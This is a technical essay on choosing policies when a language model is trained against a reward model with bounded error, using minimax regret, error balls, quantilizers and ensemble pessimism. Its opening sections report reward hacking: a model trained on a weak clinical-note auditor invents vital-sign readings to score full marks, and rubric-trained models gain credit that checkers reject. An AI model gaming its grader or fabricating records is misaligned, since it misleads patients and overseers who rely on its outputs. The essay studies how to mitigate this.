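# Minimising worst-case regret when a policy is trained on a reward model with bounded error

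## Training on a reward that is only approximately known

A large language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and produces text by sampling from them. Developers first fit it to a very large body of writing, then adjust it in post-training to make its answers more useful or more accurate. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward that developers care about, such as a physician's verdict on a clinical note or a lawyer's on a brief, is often too expensive to obtain for every output of a training run. Developers therefore optimise a cheaper substitute, such as a reward model fitted to past human ratings or a second language model instructed to grade outputs.

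This substitute, called the surrogate reward or judge, is sometimes wrong. One way to reason about the risk is to suppose the true reward lies within some fixed distance of the judge. Under each reward within that distance, a decision's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best decision for that reward. The minimax regret rule is to choose the decision whose largest regret across these rewards is smallest.

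### How a judge goes wrong

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical documentation. A small language model, the auditor, scores clinical notes by giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, one of which is a record of vital signs. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. A model trained against the auditor wrote down a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings, and the auditor gave the note 18 points out of 18. A stronger model, which stands in for the true reward and is not used in training, rated the same note 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted six invented values. The auditor's rubric awards points for documented vital signs whether or not anyone measured them, so training on it makes invented readings more common. Researchers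 call this reward hacking, which means that the auditor's score rises while the true reward stagnates or falls.

The same pattern appears with other rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions while GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three frontier models then rechecked the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but that checker costs substantially more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common. Even with the stronger checker, graders who worked without the rubric preferred the model from before training, because completeness had improved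 at the expense of factual correctness.

Good agreement between the reward model and the true reward on ordinary outputs offers little protection, because optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the trained policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. New labels of the true reward could expose the error, but they are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) treats reward queries as the dominant cost whenever a human or a verifier has to answer them. The usual remedy is to collect human comparisons on the current policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train again, but each round requires more annotation and another training run.

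### The training objective and its optimum

Write π for the base model, the model before post-training, seen as a probability distribution over the possible outputs. Write h for the true reward and j for the judge. A policy μ is any other distribution over the same outputs, and the standard objective gives it the value

J(μ) = E_μ[h] − KL(μ‖π)/β.

The first term is the average true reward of the outputs that μ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

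KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(x) log( μ(x)/π(x) ).

The KL divergence of μ from π is the average, over outputs drawn from μ, of the logarithm of the factor by which μ makes each output likelier than π does. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if μ can produce something that π never would. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty light and lets training move far from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for 1/β, while *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses β for the weight of the penalty itself.

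The best policy for this objective has a closed form. Take any reward f, let Z_f = Σ π(x) exp(βf(x)), and define

π_f(x) = π(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z_f.

This distribution is the tilt of the base model by f. It multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that it is optimal, put reward and penalty under a single sum:

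E_μ[f] − KL(μ‖π)/β = (1/β) Σ μ(x) log( π(x) exp(βf(x)) / μ(x) ).

The numerator inside the logarithm equals Z_f π_f(x), so the right-hand side becomes

(1/β) log Z_f − KL(μ‖π_f)/β.

Only the last term depends on μ, and it is zero exactly when μ = π_f. Dandapanthula and colleagues give this proof, and Zhang states the same result as a lemma for a penalty anchored at the policy that generated the training data.

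Setting f = h turns the algebra into a statement about regret. The best achievable value is J(π_h), and any other policy μ falls short of it by

J(π_h) − J(μ) = KL(μ‖π_h)/β.

The regret of a trained policy exactly equals its divergence from the policy that training on the true reward would have produced, divided by the optimisation pressure.

In a toy case, suppose the base model invents vital signs in one note out of a hundred. The true reward is 0 for an honest note and −1 for an invented one, while the judge gives 0 and +1, and β is 5. The plug-in policy, the tilt π_j obtained by treating the judge's reward as the true reward, invents vital signs in 60% of its notes. Training on the true reward would have cut the rate to about one note in 15,000. The plug-in policy has a regret of 1.02, of which roughly 0.6 is lost reward and 0.4 is the penalty for moving so far from the base model. The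 unchanged base model has a regret of only 0.008.

The jump occurs because the policy depends exponentially on the judge's error. Dividing one tilt by the other shows that π_j(x) is proportional to π_h(x) exp(β(j(x) − h(x))), so an overrating of 2 points at β = 5 multiplies the odds of an invented note by exp(10), about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss in true reward depends on the exponential of the judge's error divided by λ, so it can worsen sharply as the penalty weakens. They connect this with a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a proxy reward kept rising after a better reward had peaked and begun to fall.

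Real training only approximates the tilt. On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained far less reward than the tilt would at the same divergence from the base model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers have recently dropped the penalty. Without the penalty, the identity above no longer applies, and regret is the average reward forgone. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use regret in this sense in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so their numbers and those of Dandapanthula and colleagues measure different quantities.

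### Shapes of the error ball

No policy has a guarantee without a limit on how wrong the judge can be. The analysis sets this limit by assuming that the true reward lies in the error ball, which is the set of all rewards within a stated distance (the radius) of the judge. The choice of distance determines which mistakes this assumption permits. The last column below shows the judge's error in the toy case, which is 0 for the honest note and 2 for the invented note.

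| Shape | What the radius limits | What the judge may get wrong | Size of the toy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm | The largest error on any output | Every output at once, each by up to the radius | 2 |
| L1 | The sum of absolute errors over all outputs | A few outputs badly or many slightly | 2 |
| L2 under a named distribution | The root-mean-square error on outputs from that distribution | Outputs that the distribution rarely produces, by a wide margin | 0.2 under π, 1.55 under π_j |
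| Variance with a cap on oscillation | The spread of the error under a named distribution, and the largest gap between the errors on any two outputs | The overall level by any amount, and rare outputs up to the cap | Standard deviation 0.98 under π_j, oscillation 2 |

The sup-norm ball is the easiest to state but the least plausible, because it requires bounded error even on bizarre outputs that no one has scored. An L1 ball instead limits the total error across responses. Wang and colleagues derive it from disagreement among users, which makes the true reward a distribution over reward functions. They bound the Wasserstein distance (how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another) and prove that only the average reward matters, so the problem reduces to an ordinary ball around the learned scores for each prompt. Although the worst error in their L1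 ball can fall entirely on one response, while the worst error in a sup-norm ball affects nearly all of them, both balls lead to the same minimax-regret policy in their setting if the L1 radius is twice the sup-norm radius. An L1 radius is hard to interpret by itself because it scales with the number of possible responses. In their later analysis, Wang and colleagues also weight each error by how well the reward model's training data might cover that response, so errors on poorly covered responses are barely constrained.

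The meaning of an L2 ball depends mostly on the distribution used to measure the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the judge's error under the base model. In the toy case this error is 0.2, which is what a developer would find by checking the judge on ordinary outputs. The same mistake is nearly eight times as large when measured on the plug-in policy's own outputs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the error's spread by its variance under π_j, the model trained on the uncorrected judge. They use variance because a constant added to every reward cancels when the tilted distribution is normalised, so a judge that scores every output two points too high does no harm. A bound on variance alone would still allow large errors on rare outputs. If the error is zero everywhere except on one output with probability s, it can reach M/√(s(1−s)) there before the standard deviation reaches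 M, and this limit goes to infinity as s goes to zero. The cap on oscillation, the difference between the largest and smallest error, rules out such unbounded errors. Restricting the error to a sup-norm ball of radius M implies an oscillation cap of 2M.

The set of possible rewards can also be defined by something other than distance from the proxy's scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, include every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour, which leaves the reward unconstrained for anything that policy never does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a ball around the reward model's parameters, so the permitted errors are those that a slightly different network would make. Every version assumes that the true reward lies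 in the set, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers typically cannot verify this assumption for the set they use.

### Worst-case value and minimax regret

A developer who has a ball of plausible rewards still needs a rule for choosing among options. Suppose there are three options and only two plausible true rewards, one in which the judge is right and one in which it overrates invented readings. The values below are illustrative.

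| Option | Value if the judge is right | Value if it overrates inventions | Lowest value | Regret in each case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the base model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 and 0 | 8 |
| Train gently on the judge | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| Train hard on the judge | 10 | −4 | −4 | 0 and 6 | 6 |

A developer who simply trusts the judge trains hard. One who uses maximin chooses the option with the highest worst-case value, which is keeping the base model. One who uses minimax regret first calculates each option's regret, which is how far its value falls below the best in the same column, and then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the judge is right, the best value is 10 and keeping the base model has a regret of 8; if the judge is wrong, the best value is only 2 and gentle training has a regret of 1. Gentle training's largest regret is 3, the lowest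 of any option, so this developer trains gently.

For a whole ball F the table has one column for every reward in F and one row for every policy. With J_h for the objective under a particular true reward h, the two rules are

worst-case value: choose μ to maximise min over h in F of J_h(μ);

minimax regret: choose μ to minimise max over h in F of [ J_h(π_h) − J_h(μ) ].

The bracketed term is the regret, which under the KL-regularised objective equals KL(μ‖π_h)/β. Minimax regret therefore selects the policy whose largest divergence from any of the tilts π_h is as small as possible. When the radius is zero, both rules give the plug-in policy. Which rule suits post-training is disputed, and the answer depends on whether the developer fears a bad outcome in itself or one that another policy would have avoided.

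### Choosing a policy and choosing what to label

Recent papers apply worst-case reasoning to two separate decisions. One is which policy to train when the judge and the ball are fixed. Wang and colleagues answer with minimax regret, and Liu and colleagues with worst-case value over their correlated rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, also take the pessimistic side: they replace a single score with a distribution over possible scores and train on a soft minimum of it, which lowers the reward where the scores are uncertain. In all three cases the developer hedges against the judge's errors without locating them. (The title of *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests the same subject, but that paper concerns how to weight several sources of training data.)

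The other decision is which outputs an expert should label so that the developer can correct the judge before training on it. Dandapanthula and colleagues address this with a three-step protocol. The developer draws a small number of outputs from a query distribution ρ and obtains their true rewards, uses these labels to turn the judge j into a recalibrated reward r, and then trains the base model on r. The final policy is the ordinary tilt π_r, with no hedging, so worst-case reasoning enters only through ρ. Their proposed distribution, the envelope, minimises a worst-case factor in an upper bound on regret, which is weaker than minimising the worst-case regret itself. The envelope also needs a stronger assumption than the choice of policy does, because both the recalibrated reward and the true reward must lie in the ball.

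Both approaches need some evidence about the true reward to set the radius. Wang and colleagues score a pilot set of responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and start from the discrepancy between the scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that a radius close to the judge's root-mean-square error under π_j works well in their experiments. A developer could make the two decisions in sequence, first using the labels where the judge's errors would do the most damage, then re-estimating the radius for the corrected judge, and finally choosing a policy that hedges against the remaining error.

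## Guarding against low value or against high regret

In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians and economists debated whether to maximise worst-case value or minimise worst-case regret when making decisions without knowing the state of the world. Their arguments apply to an error ball if each possible true reward is treated as a state.

### Wald's rule and Savage's alternative

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) assigned a loss to every combination of a decision and a true distribution of the data. Wald used theorems about two-player zero-sum games to prove that, under weak conditions, some decision has the smallest worst-case loss. Savage wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that Wald never argued for the rule of choosing such a decision, beyond saying that it might appeal to some people.

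Wald's rule minimises the largest negative income, or equivalently maximises the lowest value. Savage replaced negative income with what later authors call regret. The two rules agree whenever the best option in every state has an income of zero, which Wald regarded as typical.

Savage separates the two criteria with an example about a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder has a value of −1 in either case, while using the old one has a value of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. A person who maximises the lowest value therefore buys. Savage then adds a free test. If the test is right 99% of the time and the ladder is defective, following the test yields 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09 on average, slightly worse than −1. The same person therefore buys a new ladder even when the test finds the old one sound. Following the test has an expected regret of at most 0.09,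 while always buying has a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound, so a person who minimises the largest regret follows the test.

Expert labels are also observations. A developer who maximises only the worst-case value may gain nothing from an informative but fallible label, unless it rules out some of the reward functions within the error bound.

Savage also had reservations about the regret version. The rule ignores how likely each state is, so someone following it would have had to toss a coin to decide whether to take an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what other serious options put at risk. Even then, Savage considered it a rule of thumb, and the preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.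 For a reward model, Savage's defence applies only if the error bound is small enough to make the guaranteed regret tolerable.

### Milnor's axioms and the effect of the menu

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Leonid Hurwicz had already published a characterisation using axioms from Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Two of Milnor's axioms separate the rules considered here. Under column linearity, adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking. Under row adjunction, adding a new option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones. Minimax regret satisfies column linearity and violates row adjunction, while worst-case value does the opposite.

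The following example shows both violations. Each state stands for a possible true reward, and the developer must choose one option without randomising.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret if only A and B exist | Largest regret if C exists too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

When only A and B are available, minimax regret leads to A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 4 to 10, so A's regret there rises to 10 and the developer switches to B, even though C is not chosen and the payoffs of A and B have not changed. Worst-case value leads to B with or without C, because B's payoff is never below 2. But it fails the other test, because adding the same amount to both payoffs in one state can change its choice. If the payoffs of A and B in state 2 both rise by 10, A's payoffs are 8 and 10 and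 B's are 2 and 14, so worst-case value now leads to A. With only these two options, the regrets do not change, so minimax regret still leads to A.

Savage credits the objection about menus to Chernoff and illustrates it with a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. A consistent ranking that also obeys the sure-thing principle (an option that is at least as good in every state should not rank lower) practically amounts to assigning probabilities to the states. Averaging payoffs with equal weights gives every state the same probability and satisfies both of the axioms above, but listing one state twice can change the choice. When the states are the infinitely many rewards in a ball, there is no obvious list to average over.

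Randomising makes the switch less abrupt but doesn't remove it. A developer who can randomise between A and B chooses A with probability 0.6. Once C is available, the best mixture chooses A with probability 4/9 and C otherwise, and never chooses B.

For a language model, the menu is the set of policies that count as alternatives. The regret J_h(π_h) − J_h(μ) compares μ with the best of all distributions over outputs. A developer choosing among five saved checkpoints could instead compare each one with the other four, and might then choose a different checkpoint. Banning some outputs or capping the divergence from the base model can also change the choice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO fall short of the tilt, so the usual benchmark includes policies that nobody knows how to train. Like option C, such a policy can change the decision even though it could never be deployed.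 A minimax-regret guarantee therefore requires a justification for the choice of menu as well as the choice of radius.

### Decision processes with uncertain rewards

Minimax regret entered reinforcement learning through work on rewards that users cannot state precisely. A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each action leads to new states with certain probabilities, and a reward r(s, a) gives the worth of taking action a in state s. Data can reveal the probabilities, but the reward depends on someone's preferences. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore allow r to be any vector in a feasible set F. They represent a policy by its visitation frequencies v, the discounted rate at which it takes each action in each state, so that the policy's value is simply r·v. They define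 minimax regret in three nested stages:

MMR(F) = min over policies v of max over r in F of max over policies w of (r·w − r·v).

If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any feasible reward. There is no KL penalty here, so regret is the reward forgone. Regan and Boutilier note that Savage suggested minimising maximum regret but did not endorse it. They prefer this criterion to maximising worst-case value, the standard choice in earlier work on robust decision processes, because maximising worst-case value leads to conservative policies.

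They also use regret to decide what to ask the user. A bound query asks whether r(s, a) is at least some number b, and the answer raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound on that reward. They use the minimax-regret solution to choose queries about state-action pairs whose rewards could still affect the decision. In their experiments, a rough reward function was often enough to find a near-optimal policy. Choosing outputs for an expert to label is a similar problem, except that a label gives the value itself rather than a bound on it.

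The drawback of minimising worst-case regret is that it takes more computation than maximising worst-case value. For a fixed policy, the value r·v is linear in r, so finding its lowest value over a set with flat faces is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Regret is a maximum of linear functions minus a linear function, so it is convex in r and is largest at a corner of the set. Separate upper and lower bounds on n rewards give 2ⁿ corners. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 result by Xu and Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

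Regan and Boutilier avoid listing every corner of the feasible reward set by adding constraints gradually. They find the best policy against a short list of rewards, search for the reward that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. The list usually stays short, but each search is a mixed-integer programme with one integer variable for every state-action pair. Xu and Mannor instead solve a linear programme over the nondominated policies, which are those that are optimal for some feasible reward. Each of these policies is optimal in its own region of reward space, and Oh and Kim list them faster by stepping across the boundaries between regions. Their running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, which can be very large.

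A language model has far too many possible outputs for any of these algorithms, so practical methods need a ball whose shape allows a formula. Wang and colleagues use such a ball for minimax regret, and the formulas for worst-case value are short.

### What each ball subtracts from value

Write the true reward as h = j + u, where u is the correction to the judge. Then J_h(μ) = J_j(μ) + E_μ[u], and the lowest value over the ball is J_j(μ) − P(μ), where

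P(μ) = max over u in the ball of E_μ[−u].

Maximising worst-case value is therefore ordinary training on the judge with an extra penalty P, which is determined by the shape of the ball. In the table, χ²(μ‖π) = Σ μ(x)²/π(x) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when μ = π and grows with the square of the ratio μ(x)/π(x).

| Ball of radius M | Penalty P(μ) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
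| Sup-norm | M | None |
| L2 under π | M √(1 + χ²(μ‖π)) | Moves it towards the base model |
| L2 under π_j | M √(1 + χ²(μ‖π_j)) | None |
| L1 weighted by π | M × the largest ratio μ(x)/π(x) | Puts a ceiling on the ratio |
| Variance with a cap on oscillation | Infinite | No policy ranks above another |

When the reward model's error is bounded by M in the sup norm, the worst case is that the true reward is M lower than the model predicts on every output. Every policy then loses M, so their ranking does not change and the plug-in policy, which maximises the learned reward, remains optimal. Optimising worst-case value therefore gives the developer a more cautious estimate of the result but does not protect against reward hacking.

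The outcome is different when the uniform bound applies to preference probabilities. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) let the probability that one response beats another differ by up to ρ (here a radius, not a query distribution) from the probability in the training feedback. For each pair of responses, a log-ratio measures how much training has raised one relative to the other, compared with the base model. In the worst case, the preference probability moves by ρ against the response that training favoured. This adds ρ/β times the absolute log-ratio to the loss, where β is the optimisation pressure. The extra term is zero for the base model and grows as training separates the responses, so this worst-case reasoning does change the policy.

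For the L2 ball under π, the expectation E_μ[−u] equals E_π[(μ/π)(−u)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square size of u under π, which is M, times the root-mean-square size of μ/π, which is √(1 + χ²(μ‖π)). The worst correction reaches this limit by lowering each output's reward in proportion to μ(x)/π(x), so it most reduces the reward of outputs whose probability training has raised by the largest factor. If a policy gives probability one half to an output that the base model produces once in a million samples, the penalty is about 500 times M, while the KL divergence is only 6.2.

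In the toy case of invented vital signs, setting the radius to the judge's error under π gives a penalty of 0.2 for the base model and 1.20 for the plug-in policy. The policy with the best worst-case value invents readings in about 4.6% of its notes and has a regret of about 0.05 under the true reward, while the plug-in policy invents them in 60% of its notes and has a regret of 1.02. The unchanged base model has the lowest regret of the three, 0.008, because the judge's only preference in this case is mistaken.

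Measuring the same L2 error under π_j removes the protection. The penalty is smallest at whichever policy the developer used to measure the error, so it is now smallest at μ = π_j. This plug-in policy also scores best on the judge, so it has the highest worst-case value.

### Quantilizers

The L1 ball weighted by π limits the average absolute error on the base model's outputs. The worst correction puts the whole allowance on the output with the largest ratio μ(x)/π(x), which gives the penalty in the table. A one-sided version, in which the judge may overrate outputs but never underrate them, gives the same penalty, since underrating cannot reduce a policy's value. (If the L1 ball limits an unweighted sum of errors, the penalty is M times the highest probability that μ gives to any one output.)

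If the KL term is left out and the ratio may not exceed 1/q, the best response is to take the fraction q of the base model's probability that the judge scores highest and multiply it by 1/q. Jessica Taylor proposed this policy, called a quantilizer, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the design with an agent that maximises its stock-market winnings without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the base model's highest-scoring tenth, so no output becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Harm that averages C under the base model can average at most C/q under the quantilizer. The formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also handles ties by dividing the remaining probability among outputs exactly at the threshold in proportion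 to their base probabilities.

The radius also determines q. If the judge's scores vary continuously, the optimal threshold t is the one for which the average excess E_π[max(j − t, 0)] equals M, and t is also the guaranteed value. For example, if the scores of base outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and M = 0.02, then t is 0.8 and q is 0.2. The selected outputs have an average judge score of 0.9, which the worst-case error reduces by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 to 0.8. Selecting only the top tenth raises the average judge score to 0.95 but lowers the guarantee to 0.75. With the KL penalty restored, the solution is a tilt whose ratio to π is capped.

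*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that quantilizers are worthwhile, because they restrict planning and execution uniformly, including where strong optimisation would do no harm. In the derivation, the restriction is uniform because the ball limits only the average error, so any output could be the one on which the judge is badly wrong. A developer who knows which outputs the judge scores reliably could use a narrower set of rewards and give up less performance.

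### When constants are free

The ball that Dandapanthula and colleagues use leaves the overall level of the reward free, so it contains a correction of −1,000 on every output, and also one of −1,000,000. Every policy's worst-case value is minus infinity. Regret stays finite because the constant lowers π_h and μ equally, which is Milnor's column linearity at work. For the plug-in policy, the regret under h = j + u is

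(1/β) log E_{π_j}[ exp(β(u − E_{π_j}[u])) ].

Since u never exceeds its own average by more than the oscillation cap S, this is at most S.

Ignoring reward functions under which every policy does badly can be defended. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that maximising worst-case value is the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms when the payoffs achievable in different states (here, possible reward functions) overlap. If some states always pay less than all the others, a rule that ignores them can also satisfy the axioms.

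A developer who wants a worst-case value from this ball must first fix the constant, and this choice affects which policy is optimal. One natural choice is to label some of the base model's outputs and require the average correction under π to be zero. The base model then incurs no penalty, so worst-case value favours policies closer to it. If the average correction under π_j must be zero instead, the plug-in policy incurs no penalty and remains optimal. Human comparisons cannot determine the constant, because preference probabilities in the usual Bradley–Terry model depend only on the difference between two rewards.

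### Pessimism about each output

An ensemble of reward models makes it possible to be pessimistic without stating a ball. Earlier methods averaged the members' scores, took the lowest, or subtracted a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single expression. For each output, let p be the distribution of plausible scores r. An imagined adversary may replace p with another distribution Q at a cost of KL(Q‖p)/β. Minimising the expected score plus this cost gives the effective reward

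r̃(x) = −(1/β) log E_p[ exp(−βr) ].

(Hahami and colleagues use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is 1/β here.) As β approaches zero, the weight of the penalty for changing the distribution grows without limit and r̃ approaches the mean score, while r̃ approaches the lowest score as β grows without limit. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ², r̃ is exactly the mean minus βσ²/2, so the multiple of the variance can no longer be chosen separately from β.

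If eight of ten reward models give an output a score of 1 and two give it 0, the mean is 0.8. The effective reward is 0.32 at β = 5 and 0.08 at β = 20. The normal approximation gives 0.4 and −0.8 respectively, and the second value is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. With five members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Taking the lowest score suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but it can do worse than averaging when the ensemble has few members or they share the same mistakes.

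The effective reward r̃ changes training only if uncertainty differs between outputs. When every output has the same spread of scores around its mean, r̃ equals the mean minus a constant and the policy stays the same, as in a sup-norm ball. The minus signs in r̃ penalise uncertain outputs, whereas a Bayesian derivation by Hahami and colleagues leads to (1/β) log E_p[exp(βr)], which raises their reward. Penalising uncertainty is therefore a choice to guard against reward hacking, and it needs its own justification.

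### The case for a floor

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give one such justification. They choose the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, one chosen to fit the human comparisons while giving the policy a low reward. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, provided that the data cover the other policy's responses well. Pessimism about value therefore also limits a kind of regret, but only relative to policies whose responses are well covered by the data.

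The method is also simple to run. Its objective reduces to the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, plus a term for imitating good responses. In a small example with responses a, b and c, the data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is minimal whenever b has probability zero, so the policy may give half of the probability to c, the worst of the three. The imitation term moves all of the probability to a.

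Sometimes the level of value matters in itself. In the earlier choice between keeping the base model, training gently and training hard, minimax regret selected gentle training, whose value falls to 1 if the judge overrates inventions. The base model is worth 2 in either case. A hospital that must not let its notes become less reliable than they are now therefore has reason to keep the base model. It might forgo 5 points, but those points would not compensate a patient harmed by a false record. Regret also doesn't show when every available policy is unacceptable, since the best of them still has zero regret. Worst-case value does show this, provided that the reward scale has a known zero.

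A developer can also impose the floor as a constraint and minimise the largest regret among the options that meet it. In the same example, a floor of 1 leaves the base model and gentle training, and the developer would choose gentle training because its largest regret is 1, compared with 5 for the base model. A floor of 2 leaves only the base model. Regret is measured against the best available option, and the floor determines which options are available, so changing the floor can change the ranking of options that meet both the old and new floors.

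## Policies that minimise worst-case regret over the ball

If the developer can choose any policy and training includes the usual KL penalty, the minimax regret problem has an exact solution, which ordinary training on a slightly altered reward would reach. Wang and colleagues derive an equally explicit solution for training without the penalty and build an algorithm from it. In both settings, the developer hedges against a reward model that underrates good outputs as well as one that overrates bad outputs, so the resulting policy is not always more cautious.

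### The exact solution under a KL penalty

Let A(h) = log Σ π(x) exp(βh(x)), the logarithm of the normalising constant Z_h. The best achievable value J_h(π_h) equals A(h)/β, as Dandapanthula and colleagues note, so the regret of a policy μ under the reward h is

A(h)/β − E_μ[h] + KL(μ‖π)/β.

The first term is convex in h, the second is linear, and the third does not depend on h. Regret is therefore convex in h, so a worst-case reward always lies on the ball's boundary.

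To find the best policy, imagine an adversary who draws the reward at random from the ball, with weights w and average reward h̄. The expected regret is then E_w[A(h)]/β − E_μ[h̄] + KL(μ‖π)/β. The last two terms are the ordinary training objective for h̄ with its sign reversed, so the developer's best reply is π_h̄, the tilt by the average reward. Its expected regret is

( E_w[A(h)] − A(h̄) ) / β.

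This is the amount by which the average of A exceeds A at the average, and it is never negative because A is convex. Expected regret is linear in the adversary's weights and convex in the policy, so by a standard minimax theorem the optimal value is the same whether the policy or the adversary's weights are chosen first, provided the ball is closed and, apart from constants, bounded. The smallest worst-case regret is therefore the largest value of this gap over all mixtures. The policy that attains this minimum is a tilt π_g, where g is the average reward under the adversary's best mixture.

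Tilting by an average reward gives a weighted geometric mean of the individual tilts. A developer who instead trained one policy for each reward and picked one at random would get an arithmetic mean, which has higher worst-case regret.

In information geometry, this solution is the centre of the smallest Bregman ball that encloses the error ball. The Bregman divergence B(h, g) is the height of A at h above the tangent to A at g. For tilts of a common base, it equals KL(π_g‖π_h), as Nielsen (2022) recalls in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*. Minimising the worst regret therefore means finding the g that minimises the largest B(h, g) over rewards h in the error ball. This g is the centre, and the minimax regret is the Bregman ball's radius divided by β. Bregman divergences are not symmetric, so *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) distinguishes two types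 of ball; here the centre is the second argument. According to *Bregman Power Divergences* (2026), the smallest enclosing ball of a set of points is unique and can be found by convex programming.

The judge is the centre of the error ball. The centre of the enclosing Bregman ball is usually elsewhere, because A curves more in some places than in others, and the hedge is the difference between the two centres.

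If only two rewards are plausible, the centre lies on the path of tilts between them, at the point with equal divergence to both ends. In *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011), Nielsen calls this the Chernoff point and gives a bisection search for it. The divergence there is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly samples reveal which of two distributions produced them. Minimax regret is therefore high when the two rewards would train policies whose outputs are easy to tell apart.

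### A two-output example

Suppose there are two outputs, one sound and one doubtful. The base model gives the doubtful output probability 0.01, β is 4, and the judge scores it 1 point above the sound one. In a sup-norm ball of radius 0.75, the two scores can be off by 0.75 in opposite directions, so the true margin lies between −0.5 and 2.5.

| Policy | Probability of the doubtful output | Regret if the true margin is −0.5 | Regret if the true margin is 2.5 |
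|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1.32 |
| Plug-in | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Minimax regret | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The plug-in policy has its largest regret when the judge underrates the doubtful output, because training on the true reward would then have raised that output's probability to 0.996. The minimax-regret policy reduces this regret by producing the doubtful output more often. It is the tilt for a margin of 1.10, slightly above the judge's margin of 1. The pessimistic rule of Hahami and colleagues never raises a reward above its mean, and maximising worst-case value over a sup-norm ball leaves the plug-in policy unchanged, so minimising regret gives the doubtful output the highest probability of the three approaches in this example.

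The slope of A with respect to the margin is β times the probability that the tilt gives the doubtful output. So with two outputs, the minimax-regret probability is the average of the ideal probabilities, taken uniformly over the range of the true margin. Averaging always moves the doubtful output's probability from the plug-in policy's value towards one half, raising it if that value is below one half and lowering it if above.

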